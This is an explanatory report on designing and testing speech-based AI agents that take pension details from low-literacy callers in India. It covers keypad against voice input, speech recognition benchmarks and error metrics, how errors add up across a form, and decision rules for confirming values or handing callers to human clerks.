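A spoken menu is probably harder to use than a visual one, because callers can't see the options while they decide. In a singing contest run by phone near Delhi, callers could easily choose the better of two songs but struggled to choose the best of four because they forgot the earlier ones. Most people in that test had ten to twelve years of schooling. A pension agent that reads out four ways of collecting the money gives callers a similar task. It would do better to offer two, ask which the caller prefers, and then compare that choice with the next option.

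Callers can choose from a long list by speech when they already know the answer. VideoKheti, an experimental smartphone video library for Indian farmers, let them speak or touch pictures. Speech helped when they had to pick one of 22 crops, since a cotton farmer can say "cotton" without hearing the other 21 names. Elsewhere, speech mostly gave the less educated farmers more to keep in mind, and three-quarters of low-literate users' successful interactions used touch.

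### Tests with language models

In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) asked 315 married women in rural northern India the same ten questions in six formats. The questions covered schooling, work and money, then menstruation and contraception.

| Format | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Volunteer reads a paper form aloud | 46% |
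| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Web page that speaks, with answers by tapping | 68% |
| Phone call, with spoken answers | 74% |
| Phone call with slower speech, respectful address and reassurance | 83% |
| As above, with local forms of address and sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

The phone call did 6 points better than the speaking web page, and changing how the agent spoke added another 15. If these results hold up, an office may gain more from a patient agent that uses local speech than from switching from web to phone.

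The results call for caution because Maurya did not assign the formats at random, and each volunteer handled only one format, with 15 women. Each format had only three or four volunteers, so one persuasive volunteer could have shifted the result. The only education requirement was that the women lack a university degree, and 18% had some secondary education. The scores count questions answered, so an answer that the agent misunderstood would still raise them. The paper interview's low score may also partly reflect embarrassment about discussing contraception face to face, so it is poor evidence that a widow would rather give her account number to a machine than to a clerk.

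*First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) compares two tools for finding government benefits. Fifteen low-income participants in India used myScheme, the government's form-based app, and Prabodhini, a voice prototype built on a language model. The researchers conclude that conversation better fits how such users think and work. The sample is small, and the two products differ in more than the use of voice. The study gives some support for letting the widow ask aloud why her money stopped, but it did not test whether a voice agent can take down her new account number.

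### Choosing by task

Speech suits open questions. A widow can say "my pension has not come" without knowing which menu option covers a suspended payment. Speech also removes most of the menu, where older systems lost callers.

The keypad is better for long numbers, at least to begin with. All 90 people interviewed by Medhi and colleagues were comfortable dialling digits, including those who did not own a phone. Half had trouble with keys whose meaning changed from screen to screen, and those who tried to enter codes could not find the star and hash symbols. So the agent can ask the widow to key in her account number, but should not tell her to finish by pressing hash. It can end the entry when it has the expected number of digits.

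Keypad entry is also prone to error. In the symptom-reporting experiment, participants entered roughly one number in twelve incorrectly, although they could read and had practised. These mistakes made up about half of all errors in the experiment. Some participants had trouble with the keys or with correcting a mistake, and others misplaced a decimal point, which would not happen with an account number. Medhi Thies describes an automated telephone survey of Indian job seekers that also had errors in answers of several digits, but none in multiple-choice answers.

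The human operator took down spoken numbers almost perfectly. The case for the keypad therefore depends on software recognizing digits less accurately than a person does. If software recognized each digit with the Gujarati system's 94% accuracy, and errors were independent, it would get a ten-digit number right only 54% of the time. Recognition is better now, but how much better depends on the language and the phone line. If the office's own tests show that callers speak digits more accurately than they key them, it should let them speak. Either way, the agent has to repeat the number back. Callers should always key in PINs, because anyone nearby can hear a spoken one.

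Pictures help callers with smartphones compare options. Hand-drawn pictures are the safest kind, because in a test with 200 people, low-literate users understood them better than photographs or icons. The widow might look at drawings of a bank, a post office and a visiting agent while the voice agent explains each one. The voice agent could also give the kind of encouragement that researchers gave in Bangalore, though none of these studies tested that. On a basic phone, the fallback is to offer two spoken options at a time.

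A human operator should take calls from people who don't understand what the service is for, or whose problem doesn't fit the agent's questions. In Bangalore, repeated prompts did not help people who were lost in this way. Medhi and colleagues suggest letting callers try the automated system first and passing them to an operator if they run into trouble. The cost of using operators depends heavily on wages. In the Indian job survey, the automated line cost only about a third less than operators because its calls took 2.5 times as long, and that figure excludes the cost of building and maintaining the line.

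Changing channels during a call can be hard for callers. The farmers who used the keypad in Gujarat had difficulty when the last task required them to speak instead. Many farmers in both groups also answered too early or not at all, because nobody had told them to wait for the beep. One switch, for the account number, is probably worthwhile if the agent says plainly, "Now press the numbers on your card, one at a time." Callers should also be free to ignore the suggestion. When the Gujarati line opened to 50 farmers, 70% of calls in the first month used the keypad, according to slides presented by Patel and colleagues.

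### Noise, privacy and the cost of the call

The Gujarat experiment took place in quiet rooms, with the keypad on a table or the phone connected to a headset. A caller in a market has to take the phone from her ear to press a key, and may miss the next instruction. The agent should finish everything else it has to say before it asks for digits, then give her plenty of time. With keypad tones, though, background voices cannot make the agent mistake a four for a five. Bad lines also affect calls with human operators. In the symptom-reporting experiment, calls dropped and the sound was sometimes unintelligible. Only one of the 13 participants liked the operator best, even though the operator was accurate.

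Speaking aloud also lets people nearby hear the caller, and many callers share a phone or have a helper beside them. Users in Botswana found the keypad more private. One woman who tried VideoKheti was shy of speaking because her in-laws were listening outside the door. An agent can reduce the problem by including the sensitive details in a yes-or-no question, so that people nearby hear only "yes" or "no". If the phone is on loudspeaker, they hear the question as well, so callers should still be able to answer with the keypad.

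Calls can also be expensive for people on low incomes. When Medhi and colleagues conducted their interviews, a one-minute call in the Philippines cost about seven times as much as a text message. A caller who is watching her credit may hang up before the agent has finished checking her details. Super Abbu, a Pakistani health line for fathers, is free to callers because it disconnects each incoming call and rings the person back. *Usage and Feedback from a 3 Week Launch* (2018) notes that such a line works on any type of phone. If a pension office did the same, or paid for a toll-free number, the widow would not need a smartphone or credit to report that her pension had stopped.

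## Measuring how well the system hears its callers

Whether the widow should speak her account number or key it in depends on how often the software gets a spoken number right. Most published tests don't show this because they report word error rate, which counts every word equally.

### Word error rate and its alternatives

A tester finds a system's word error rate by comparing its transcript with one written by a careful listener. Suppose the widow says, "My neighbour says the number is four one seven nine." The sentence has ten words, so each wrong, missing or added word adds 10 percentage points to the error rate.

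| Software's transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| My neighbor says the number is four one seven nine | 1 wrong | 10% | None |
| My neighbour says the number is four one seven five | 1 wrong | 10% | Her pension goes to the wrong account |
| My neighbour says the number is 4179 | 1 wrong, 3 missing | 40% | None |

The wrong digit costs no more than the American spelling, and the transcript with the worst score is correct.

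Harmless differences are especially common in Indian languages. Sarvam AI's *Evaluating Indian Language ASR* (ASR is automatic speech recognition) gives the example of a Hindi speaker who uses the English word "doctor" in a five-word sentence. If the listener writes the word in Latin letters and the software writes it in Hindi script, the error rate is 20%. Sarvam sells speech recognition and benefits from more forgiving scores, but researchers elsewhere have found the same problem. In *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) had three people transcribe each of 5,050 Hindi recordings. Even without punctuation, the three transcripts differed for about three-quarters of the recordings. The average error rate of ten systems was 24.8% against a single transcript, but 17.8% when a word could match any of the three.

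Meaning-aware scoring counts a difference in the transcript as an error only if it changes the meaning of what the caller said. One method is to list the acceptable versions in advance. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose alternative spellings and number formats, which native speakers then corrected. Accepting these alternatives lowered the measured error rate of the best model they tested by an average of 6.3 percentage points. It also reduced that model's lead over one competitor from 18.1 points to 11.5, so the ordinary measure had exaggerated the difference between the two models.

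Another method is to use a language model to assess each mismatch. In Sarvam AI's version, a mismatch doesn't count as an error if the model finds that the two phrases mean the same or sound alike. The second condition is risky for a pension office, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and are the kind of words that software confuses. Sarvam tells the model to ignore a mismatch only when it is certain, which reduces the risk but still relies on the model's judgement.

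Sarvam therefore adds a separate score for details such as names, dates and numbers. If the software transcribes an account number ending in 3210 as 3220, the transcript still shows what the caller wants, but the account number is wrong. For banking, Sarvam recommends that at least 95% of details be right. That is too low for the widow's account number, since it would allow one number in twenty to be wrong.

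An office can also give important words more weight when it counts errors. M S, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, gave crop and pest names four times the weight of ordinary words. Google's speech recognition had the lowest ordinary error rate in Hindi, at 16.2%, but its weighted rate was 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ordinary rate of 18.5% and the lowest weighted rate, 13.3%. A pension office would put its heaviest weights on digits, names and the word "not", so it might reasonably buy a different product from a farm adviser.

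### FormBharo

A more direct check is whether the form is right at the end of the call. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a voice agent that enrols mothers in a health programme, a job frontline health workers do one mother at a time. ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, is piloting the agent in rural Maharashtra with low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers. The programme covers pregnancy and the months after birth.

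FormBharo uses language models only for tasks that need them. After speech recognition transcribes the mother's answer, one language model picks out the values for the form. Fixed rules then check each value, for example that a phone number has ten digits and a date of birth is in the past. If a value fails, the agent asks again, up to a limit, and then skips the field or ends the call, depending on how important the field is. The rules also determine the next question, so the agent asks a mother who says she is pregnant how many months along she is, and asks other mothers about their babies. A second language model puts the question into natural Hindi.

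The form has 12 fields:

- the mother's name, district and clinic
- whether she is pregnant, and for how many months
- her child's name and date of birth
- whether the clinic has the number she is calling from, and the right number if not
- whether she uses that number for WhatsApp, and the right number if not
- the last four digits of her Aadhaar, the national ID

No mother answers all 12, because some questions depend on earlier answers. A complete call covers between 8 and 11.

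To test the agent without exposing real mothers' data, Dalmia and colleagues invented five callers and had a language model write their answers. They deliberately included names that are hard to spell and numbers that people say in several ways. Five women aged 18 to 35, all native Hindi speakers, recorded the answers under four conditions: ideal, background noise, microphone close or far away, and fast or slow speech. Each invented caller could take 48 routes through the form, so covering every route in all four conditions took 960 simulated calls, which the researchers assembled from 380 recordings.

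They measured form completion, the share of fields that hold the right value when the call ends. Digits, dates and yes-or-no answers had to match exactly. For the names of people and the clinic, a language model accepted alternative spellings such as "Lakshmi" and "Laxmi". This division is sensible because a different spelling of a name, unlike a different digit, may be harmless.

The 11 language models filled in 92.8% to 100% of fields correctly when given correct transcripts, and nine exceeded 98%. They did much worse with transcripts of the actual recordings.

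| Speech recognition | Median form completion | Median fall from correct transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 91.8% | 7.4 points |
| Saaras v3 | 90.7% | 7.7 points |
| Nova-3 | 85.5% | 13.6 points |

The largest drop was about 41 points, when the language model GLM-5.1 used Scribe's transcripts. The same model scored 90.9% with Saaras's transcripts, so the problem was specific to its pairing with Scribe.

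The results also show that ordinary word error rate can badly mislead a buyer. All five speech recognition systems in the test had rates between 83% and 101%, presumably because they wrote words and numbers differently from the reference transcripts. Nova-3 had the lowest rate of the five but the worst form completion of the three systems above. Sarvam's meaning-aware measure gave rates of 5.5% to 12.7% and ranked those three systems in the same order as form completion did.

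The rules repaired some of the language models' mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash handled only 96.0% of individual answers correctly, but its forms were perfect when the transcripts were correct. All its mistakes were numbers in the wrong data format, which the rules converted. The rules cannot repair a phone number with one wrong digit, because the number still has ten digits.

GPT-5.5 scored highest on individual answers from correct transcripts, at 99.8%, but came tenth of 11 on form completion with Scribe's transcripts. GPT-4.1 scored lowest on individual answers but came seventh on form completion. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring, because the individual-answer score also penalised models for a poor acknowledgement, such as a grunt, which does no harm to the form. But an office that chose each component by its own score would still have chosen badly. The researchers chose Scribe and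 Gemini 3.5 Flash, which together got 92.5% of fields right. One model scored a point higher but was too slow for a phone call.

Real calls could go worse than these simulated ones. The answers were scripted and complete, whereas real callers change their minds or give partial answers. Each call had at most one acoustic problem, so nobody spoke quickly in a noisy room. The recordings also include sound that a phone line would lose. All the speech is in Hindi, and five speakers are too few to represent the mothers of one state, let alone India.

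Real calls could go better than tests on recordings in one respect, because a mother can answer when the agent repeats a question. But the agent loses points on the benchmark for repeating a caller's answer back to her, which is how she would discover a wrong digit. Dalmia and colleagues report no accuracy figures from the pilot, and acknowledge that a large launch would need ways to confirm and correct what the agent records.

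### Which callers the software mishears

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on unscripted phone conversations by 36,691 people in 15 languages, and counted alternative spellings as correct. The best system overall, Sarvam Audio, had an error rate of 5.0% in Hindi, 17.6% in Chhattisgarhi, 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. India's census counts Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi as forms of Hindi, so a service that supports "Hindi" may seem to cover millions of people for whom its error rate is about four times the rate for Hindi.

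Error rates also varied by where people lived. Average rates ranged from about 4% in the district of Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat. Chhattisgarhi speakers who had moved to Tamil Nadu, in the far south, had rates of 55% to 65%. Many answers to a form last less than two seconds, and in stretches of speech that short, Amazon's system got 18.7% of words wrong, compared with 10.5% in stretches longer than five seconds. This is probably because short answers provide less context.

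These tests are much harder than the ones companies often quote. *Building Voice of India* (2026), by Josh Talks, the company that collected the recordings, compares them with FLEURS, a public test in which people read sentences aloud. GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6% on the Tamil part of FLEURS and 64.2% on Tamil phone conversations. Reading tests are also flawed for this purpose because they exclude people who cannot read.

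Even so, *Voice of India* probably contains few speakers with low literacy, because Josh Talks recruited people through its online platform and had them record themselves through an app. Two other studies used speech from people more like the callers considered here. M S and colleagues used 10,934 real questions that farmers and farm advisers had spoken into an advice app. Joshi, George and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Every Voice*, recorded village women in Uttar Pradesh, some of whom had little or no schooling.

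| Language | Lowest error rate, speakers recruited online | Lowest error rate, rural speakers | Rural speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 16.2% | Farmers and advisers in Bihar |
| Telugu | 18.2% | 33.2% | Farmers and advisers |
| Odia | 14.0% | 35.1% | Farmers and advisers |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4% | 29.1% | Village women |

Part of the gap arises because the rural studies used older systems and counted alternative spellings as errors. In the work on spelling variants, accepting them lowered the best model's error rate by about 4 points in Hindi, 8 in Odia and 9 in Telugu. A substantial difference remains in each language, so an office should not assume that the error rates in the first column will hold for its callers.

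The lowest error rate for the village women was 33.3% with software trained on existing recordings. Joshi and colleagues recorded 25 to 30 seconds of speech from each of 100 other women and used speech synthesis to produce 100 hours of Bhojpuri in their voices. Training the software on this speech and 100 hours of synthetic Hindi lowered the error rate to 29.1%. The rate was 30.5% on questions about government schemes. The test covers only 51 women and 72 minutes of speech, but it suggests that a modest amount of recording can help a neglected language.

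Farmers' recordings often contain other people talking. M S and colleagues found that Gemini's Hindi error rate was 53.5% when they counted everything it transcribed, and 18.5% when they kept only the best-matching speaker. The same problem arises when a neighbour helps a widow with her call. Noise also affects some systems much more than others. Pulikodan and colleagues found that one system's error rate was 3.7 points higher on very noisy recordings than on very clear ones, while another's was 34.1 points higher.

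Differences between men and women are smaller and less consistent. In *Voice of India*, the software recognized women's speech better by 3 to 4 points. For *AfriBED*, Sikasote, Suleman and Buys (2026) had students in Zambia read the same sentences in two local languages, so differences in wording could not affect the result. All four models recognized men's speech slightly better in Bemba and women's speech better in Nyanja.

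In Nyanja, the difference in error rates between men and women comes almost entirely from people who learned it as a second language. One model's character error rate (the same formula applied to letters) was about 25% for native speakers of either sex, 40% for non-native women and 55% for non-native men. Background noise may account for some of the difference. An office that saw only the overall figures for men and women would not see which callers most need help.

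Results for other African languages vary just as widely. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on spontaneous speech. The best system, made by the researchers' employer, had an average error rate of 23.8% across 14 languages, with 6.6% in Kinyarwanda and 39.3% in Luganda. Its error rate on sentences containing numbers was 20.3%, but that figure covers every word in those sentences, so it does not show how often the system got the numbers right.

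Offices that need free software have fewer options. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available models on 39 African languages, and the best typically got about a third of words wrong. *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) trained models specifically for Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and reached a word error rate of 38%.

### How errors add up

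A form is correct only if every field is correct, so the share of correct forms can be much lower than the field accuracy. If a form has 12 fields, each is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, about 78% of forms (0.98^12) would have no errors, and more than one caller in five would have an error in her record.

Errors are not independent, because a caller with a strong accent or a bad line will probably have several. When errors cluster, more forms are perfect, but the faulty ones contain more errors. If all the errors fell on the same callers, 98% of forms would be perfect and the other 2% would be wrong in every field. If no form had more than one error, 76% would be perfect. The 78% figure is therefore close to the worst case for the number of faulty forms. Clustering concentrates the harm on fewer people, probably those with the least common dialects.

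The combination that Dalmia and colleagues chose gets 92.5% of fields right. By the same calculation, only 39% of 12-field forms would have no errors. This is a rough estimate, because their calls skip some fields and they do not report how many whole forms were correct.

Working backwards from a target shows how accurate the software must be. For 95% of 12-field forms to be fully correct, each field must be right about 99.6% of the time. To get 98% of ten-digit account numbers right, the software must recognise each digit correctly about 99.8% of the time. Published word error rates don't show whether it can recognise digits that accurately.

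### Testing with real callers

So the office has to run its own test, with recordings of people like its callers. To record women, Joshi and colleagues worked through local health workers whom the women already trusted. These workers helped explain what the recordings were for, how the researchers would store them and what the women would earn. Female coordinators helped the women take part. A pension office could do the same through village officials or charities, and should make clear that refusing will not affect anyone's pension.

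The recordings should be made over an ordinary phone line, in the places people call from. Callers should answer the agent's real questions in their own words. They can read digits from a card, but a test that asks them to read whole sentences aloud would exclude the people with low literacy whom the service is for.

Full transcripts take a long time to produce. In the Bhojpuri project, one transcriber completed about 20 minutes of speech in a working day. The office can avoid most of this work, because it needs only the right value for each field. With permission, a helper can copy the account number from the caller's card and compare it with what the software recorded.

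The office should then score each field on its own and count wrong values separately from missing ones, because a missing value prompts the agent to ask again, while a wrong one may go into the record unnoticed. It should break the results down by dialect, district, sex, age, whether the caller is speaking her first language, and whether anyone else was talking. Suppose the software gets 99% of account numbers right for 900 Hindi speakers and 80% right for 100 Bhojpuri speakers. The average is 97%, even though one in five Bhojpuri speakers has a wrong number.

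Each group needs enough different people, and recording the same few many times doesn't make up for having too few. If the system hears 150 account numbers from a group without a mistake, its true error rate for that group is probably below 2%, by the same rule as for the clerks' checks. If it makes two errors among 100 callers, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

The office should set a minimum accuracy for each important field before it sees the results, and commit to not launching in any language where a group falls below it. *Voice of India* mentions a 20% word error rate as a common threshold for usability, but this is a poor guide to accuracy on account numbers. If clerks check every change, a reasonable minimum might be 98% of account numbers correct in every group. If speech input falls short in a language, the office can test whether keypad input does better and, if it doesn't,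 keep human operators for that language.

If the office does not launch in Bhojpuri, many Bhojpuri speakers will call the Hindi line because it is the only one there is. The office should therefore include them in its test of the Hindi service and apply the same floor to them.

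## Deciding when to act, ask again or hand over

If the software gets 98% of account numbers right, it gets one in fifty wrong, and the agent can't reliably identify which one. For each value the caller gives, the agent can act on it, ask the caller about it, or hand over, which means passing the call and the information collected so far to a human worker. The best choice depends on how likely the value is to be right and how much a mistake would harm the caller.

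### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that the agent heard the value correctly, and q the chance that it has the right value after asking about it. Acting on a wrong value causes a loss L, and asking costs a. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is the chance of an error times the loss, or (1 − p)L. If it asks first, the expected cost is a + (1 − q)L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

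(q − p)L > a

The agent should ask again when asking would prevent more expected loss than it adds. Handing over to a clerk has an expected loss of h + eL, where h is the loss from the handover itself, e is the rate at which clerks make mistakes and L is the loss from a mistake. The agent should act, ask again or hand over, depending on which has the lowest expected loss.

Minutes of the caller's time are a convenient unit for comparing the options. Suppose a wrong account number would take the widow 600 minutes to deal with, including phone calls, trips to the office and borrowing from relatives. Asking takes half a minute and raises the chance of a correct number from 95% to 98%. A handover takes 15 minutes, mostly waiting, and leaves an error rate of 0.5%. The table compares her with a caller whose dialect the software recognizes poorly, for whom asking raises the chance from 80% to only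 90%.

| Option | The widow | Caller with the badly heard dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes | 0.20 × 600 = 120 minutes |
| Ask first | 0.5 + 0.02 × 600 = 12.5 minutes | 0.5 + 0.10 × 600 = 60.5 minutes |
| Hand over | 15 + 0.005 × 600 = 18 minutes | 15 + 0.005 × 600 = 18 minutes |

The agent should ask the widow about the number and hand the other caller to a clerk.

The figure of 600 minutes is a guess, but with these chances, asking the widow is better than acting at once whenever she would lose more than about 17 minutes to a mistake. The choice between asking and handing over is much closer, and handing over is better for her if q is below about 97.1%.

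It also depends on how long callers wait for a clerk. With the 59-minute average hold on the US Social Security line, the loss from a handover would be at least 62 minutes, slightly more than the loss from asking the caller whose dialect the agent recognizes poorly. Under the rule, the agent would then keep a caller whose number it gets wrong one time in ten, which is a reason to hire more clerks.

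Clerk approval changes the result in a better way, by reducing the time lost to each mistake. Suppose clerks catch nine in ten wrong numbers before the change takes effect, and each one they catch requires a 30-minute follow-up call with the caller. The average loss from a wrong number falls from 600 minutes to 87. For the caller whose dialect the agent recognizes poorly, asking now loses about 9 minutes and a handover about 15, so the agent can safely take down the number itself.

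The agent doesn't need to ask a question before a harmless lookup. Suppose the widow asks when the pension office in her town opens, and the agent replies, "The Rampur office opens at ten." If it misheard the town, she will notice and correct it, which would take perhaps a minute. Even a question that prevented every such error would save her only three seconds on average, and would take thirty seconds. But the error wastes so little time only because she can recognise it. If the agent mishears her age and wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify for a pension, she may never apply, so it should check her age first.

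### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Researchers worked out most of this reasoning for older phone systems. Paek and Horvitz, in *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, proposed choosing the response with the highest expected utility, so that a system asks more often when mistakes are serious. They contrast opening the next email, which is easy to undo, with a clean reinstallation of an operating system, which is not. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, used calls to a room-booking system to estimate how much harm different errors did. From these estimates they set how unsure the system must be, at each point in the conversation, before it rejects what it heard.

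Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, counted the syllables that errors and checks added to a conversation, because the total number spoken best predicted user satisfaction with a system that gave walking directions. A misheard destination added about 262 syllables, while getting a rejected piece of information again took about 15. By this calculation, the system should nearly always check the destination. It should never stop to check whether the user said a nearby building had two storeys, because that detail barely narrows down where the user is.

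An agent can check what it heard explicitly or implicitly. In explicit confirmation, it asks, "Did you say four, one, seven, nine?" and waits for an answer. In implicit confirmation, it says, "Account four, one, seven, nine. Which bank is that with?" and treats the number as correct unless the caller objects. Implicit confirmation is faster, but callers often let errors pass. In Bohus (2007), *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, users of a room-booking system failed to correct 10% of wrong explicit confirmations and 51.5% of wrong implicit ones. Users of Skantze's system left 82% of wrong implicit confirmations uncorrected, partly because it spoke in short fragments whose purpose they often didn't recognise.

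Users were sometimes right not to correct the system. Bohus found that they mostly ignored errors that didn't affect their booking, such as a whiteboard they hadn't asked for. An error in the widow's account number always matters, so the agent should confirm the number explicitly and use implicit confirmation only for details such as the town.

The agent also has to understand corrections that don't include the word "no". When the explicit question contained a wrong value, only 72% of users' replies included "no" or something similar. Most of the others repeated the right value. If the widow answers "four, one, seven, five", she is correcting the number.

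### Where confidence scores come from

To apply the rule, the agent needs an estimate of p. It usually uses the confidence score, which is the system's own estimate of the probability that it heard or understood correctly. At each step, the speech recognition system assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it might write next, and the score is typically the probability of the one it chose. The score for a whole account number has to combine the scores for its digits, so ten digits at 99% each give only about 90%.

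Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that about 80 of every 100 words scored 0.8 are correct. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested this by adding noise to recorded English sentences. When the noise was much louder than the speech, 10–20% of all words and fragments were wrong despite a score above 0.7. The share was still about 5% when the speech was clearly louder than the noise. A small add-on trained to lower suspicious scores reduced the share in loud noise from 11.1% to 6.6% on average.

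Confidence scores are also poor at picking out individual mistakes. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine speech recognition systems on 90 English recordings and flagged every word that scored below a threshold. Even with the best threshold for each recording, chosen in hindsight, they missed about half of the errors, and about half of the flagged words were correct. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for one system and 0.94 for another, so an office that changes supplier has to set its thresholds again. A word that the system leaves out has no score, which is one reason to check that an account number has the right number of digits.

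The agent should always ask about account numbers, because these scores aren't good enough to justify skipping the question. In the widow's example, asking fixes three errors in five. At that rate, skipping the question makes sense only if the number is more than 99.8% likely to be right. The agent can use the score to decide whether to ask about less important details and to spot callers who need a clerk.

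### One threshold for different callers

Suppose a wrong appointment date wastes 20 minutes of the caller's time, and asking again takes half a minute and fixes three errors in five. The agent should ask again whenever the date has less than about a 96% chance of being right, so the office sets the threshold for accepting a date at a score of 0.96. Among Hindi speakers, dates with a score of 0.97 are right 97% of the time, so the agent is right to accept them. Among Bhojpuri speakers, dates with the same score are right only 85% of the time, but the agent still accepts them, and 15 in 100 of these callers get a wrong date without being asked again.

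A confidence threshold that works in English can work poorly in other languages. *XDecideBench* (2026) tested language models on written text, using thresholds that kept errors among accepted English answers near 5%. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same thresholds gave error rates of 7.8–12.4% in German and French. The rate reached 22.4% for one model in languages with little text on the web. On a second task, errors stayed near 5%, but far fewer answers passed than in English. For one model, the thresholds accepted 46.8% of English answers and only 10.8% of Swahili ones. A phone service with a similar gap would have to ask Swahili speakers many more questions or send more of them to wait for a clerk.

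*Does System One Transfer?* (2026), however, found that one model's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy on Indonesian regional languages, so its scores still matched its accuracy on average. But the scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than they were in Indonesian, so a confidence threshold removed fewer errors for each answer it held back.

Confidence scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones are harder for an office to fix than scores that are too high. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven models the same written exam questions in English and 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English, but only 60% of the time in the African languages, where guessing would give 50%. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model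 could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration didn't raise that share, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Grimbly warns that the African-language questions may be harder for the models, but the scores are unhelpful to a pension office either way.

The office can check its scores using the test recordings of its callers. For each language and dialect, it should compare the scores with how often the values were right, then set a separate threshold. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes this approach in software that identifies people by their voices. Separate thresholds by gender and by children's age reduced wrongful rejections without letting in more impostors. The agent can select the threshold using the language the caller chose and the district in her file. If it has neither, it should use the strictest threshold.

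Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language still leaves some callers with more questions to answer. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a model could accept 80% of written requests in English with a threshold that allowed 5% errors. When each language had its own threshold allowing the same error rate, the average acceptance rate across languages was 14 percentage points lower than in English.

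### How well voice agents collect exact details

The widow's example assumes that asking fixes three errors in five, which published tests suggest is optimistic. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) gave voice agents 200 tasks, 20 for each of ten kinds of detail, including dates, phone numbers, people's names, addresses and medications. In each task, the agent had to get one missing value from a simulated caller and save it exactly.

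The researchers tested an OpenAI voice model at two reasoning settings, one Google model and one xAI model. Each did every task in ordinary sound, in heavy noise, and with interruptions and restarts. An agent that exchanged text with the caller passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty came from the speech. The voice agents averaged about 54% in ordinary sound. They got 14–41% of tasks right in all three conditions, which is a stricter measure.

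In these calls, the agents at first chose when to check a value. The researchers then prescribed a routine. The agent asks for the value, then either has the caller spell it or reads back what it heard so that the caller can accept or correct it. The agent corrects any mistake and gets a confirmation before saving the value. This routine raised success across all three conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points, to between 37% and 54%, and added 21 to 28 seconds per call. In ordinary sound, the gain was at least 15 points. With a 15-point gain, the routine saves time overall if a mistake would take up more than about three minutes of the caller's time.

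Agents that chose which values to check often left wrong ones unchecked. The OpenAI model at its higher setting and the Google model checked about two-thirds of their wrong values and half of their correct ones. The xAI model checked nearly all of its values. But when the agents checked a wrong value, they ended up with the right one only 24–37% of the time. They often repeated the error or invented a new value.

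| What the agent did about a wrong value | Share that ended up right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Read-back only | 26% |
| Spelling only | 24% |
| Both | 35% |

The agents may have checked the harder values more often, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each step helps. Still, repair rates this low would change the decision for the widow. If asking fixes only 30% of errors, it raises the chance of a correct number from 95% to 96.5%. Asking then loses an average of 21.5 minutes, compared with 18 for a handover, so handing over becomes the better choice. An office therefore has to measure both how often its agent mishears and how often the agent's questions fix an error.

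The agents also put more effort into checking hard and unfamiliar values, but none did so for the caller voice it heard worst, even though its success rate with that voice was 15 to 28 points lower than with its best. Training may eventually improve agents' judgement about when to ask, but for now the office should prescribe the checks for values where an error would have serious consequences, and enforce them in code.

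The agents got numbers right more often than words. With the agents choosing when to check, they got 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers right in all three conditions, compared with 30% of people's names, 10% of addresses and 2% of medications. The widow's account number is all digits, so it is probably most like a phone number.

Real calls could easily go worse. The simulated caller spelled accurately whenever the agent asked, and corrected the agent when it read details back wrongly. The caller also received the agent's words as text, so a mispronounced digit could not mislead it. All the calls were in English.

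### When the caller cannot spell

The routine's biggest weakness for low-literacy callers is that it relies on spelling. The widow can manage digits, but she can't spell her surname or the name of her village, so the office needs other ways to check such details. No published study appears to have tested any of the following as a replacement for spelling with callers who cannot read.

| Instead of spelling | Suitable for | Evidence |
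|---|---|---|
| Keypad digits | Account, phone and ID numbers | Tested with low-literacy callers in older phone systems, but not against current speech recognition |
| Matching against existing records | Names, addresses and ID numbers on file | Proposal, with some support from simulated calls |
| Choosing between two spoken options | Villages, banks, clinics | Tested for choosing songs, but only a proposal for fixing misheard words |
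| Storing a recording for a clerk to hear | New names and addresses | Proposal |

Keypad input is the most established of these, but callers make keying errors too, so the agent still has to read the number back.

When the office already has the information, the agent can match the caller's answer against it instead of asking her to spell it. The widow's name is in her file, so the agent only has to check whether what she said could be that name. It should ask her to say her name and never offer the one in the file, because doing so would help an impostor. Many people in one district may share a name, so the agent also needs another detail, such as her date of birth.

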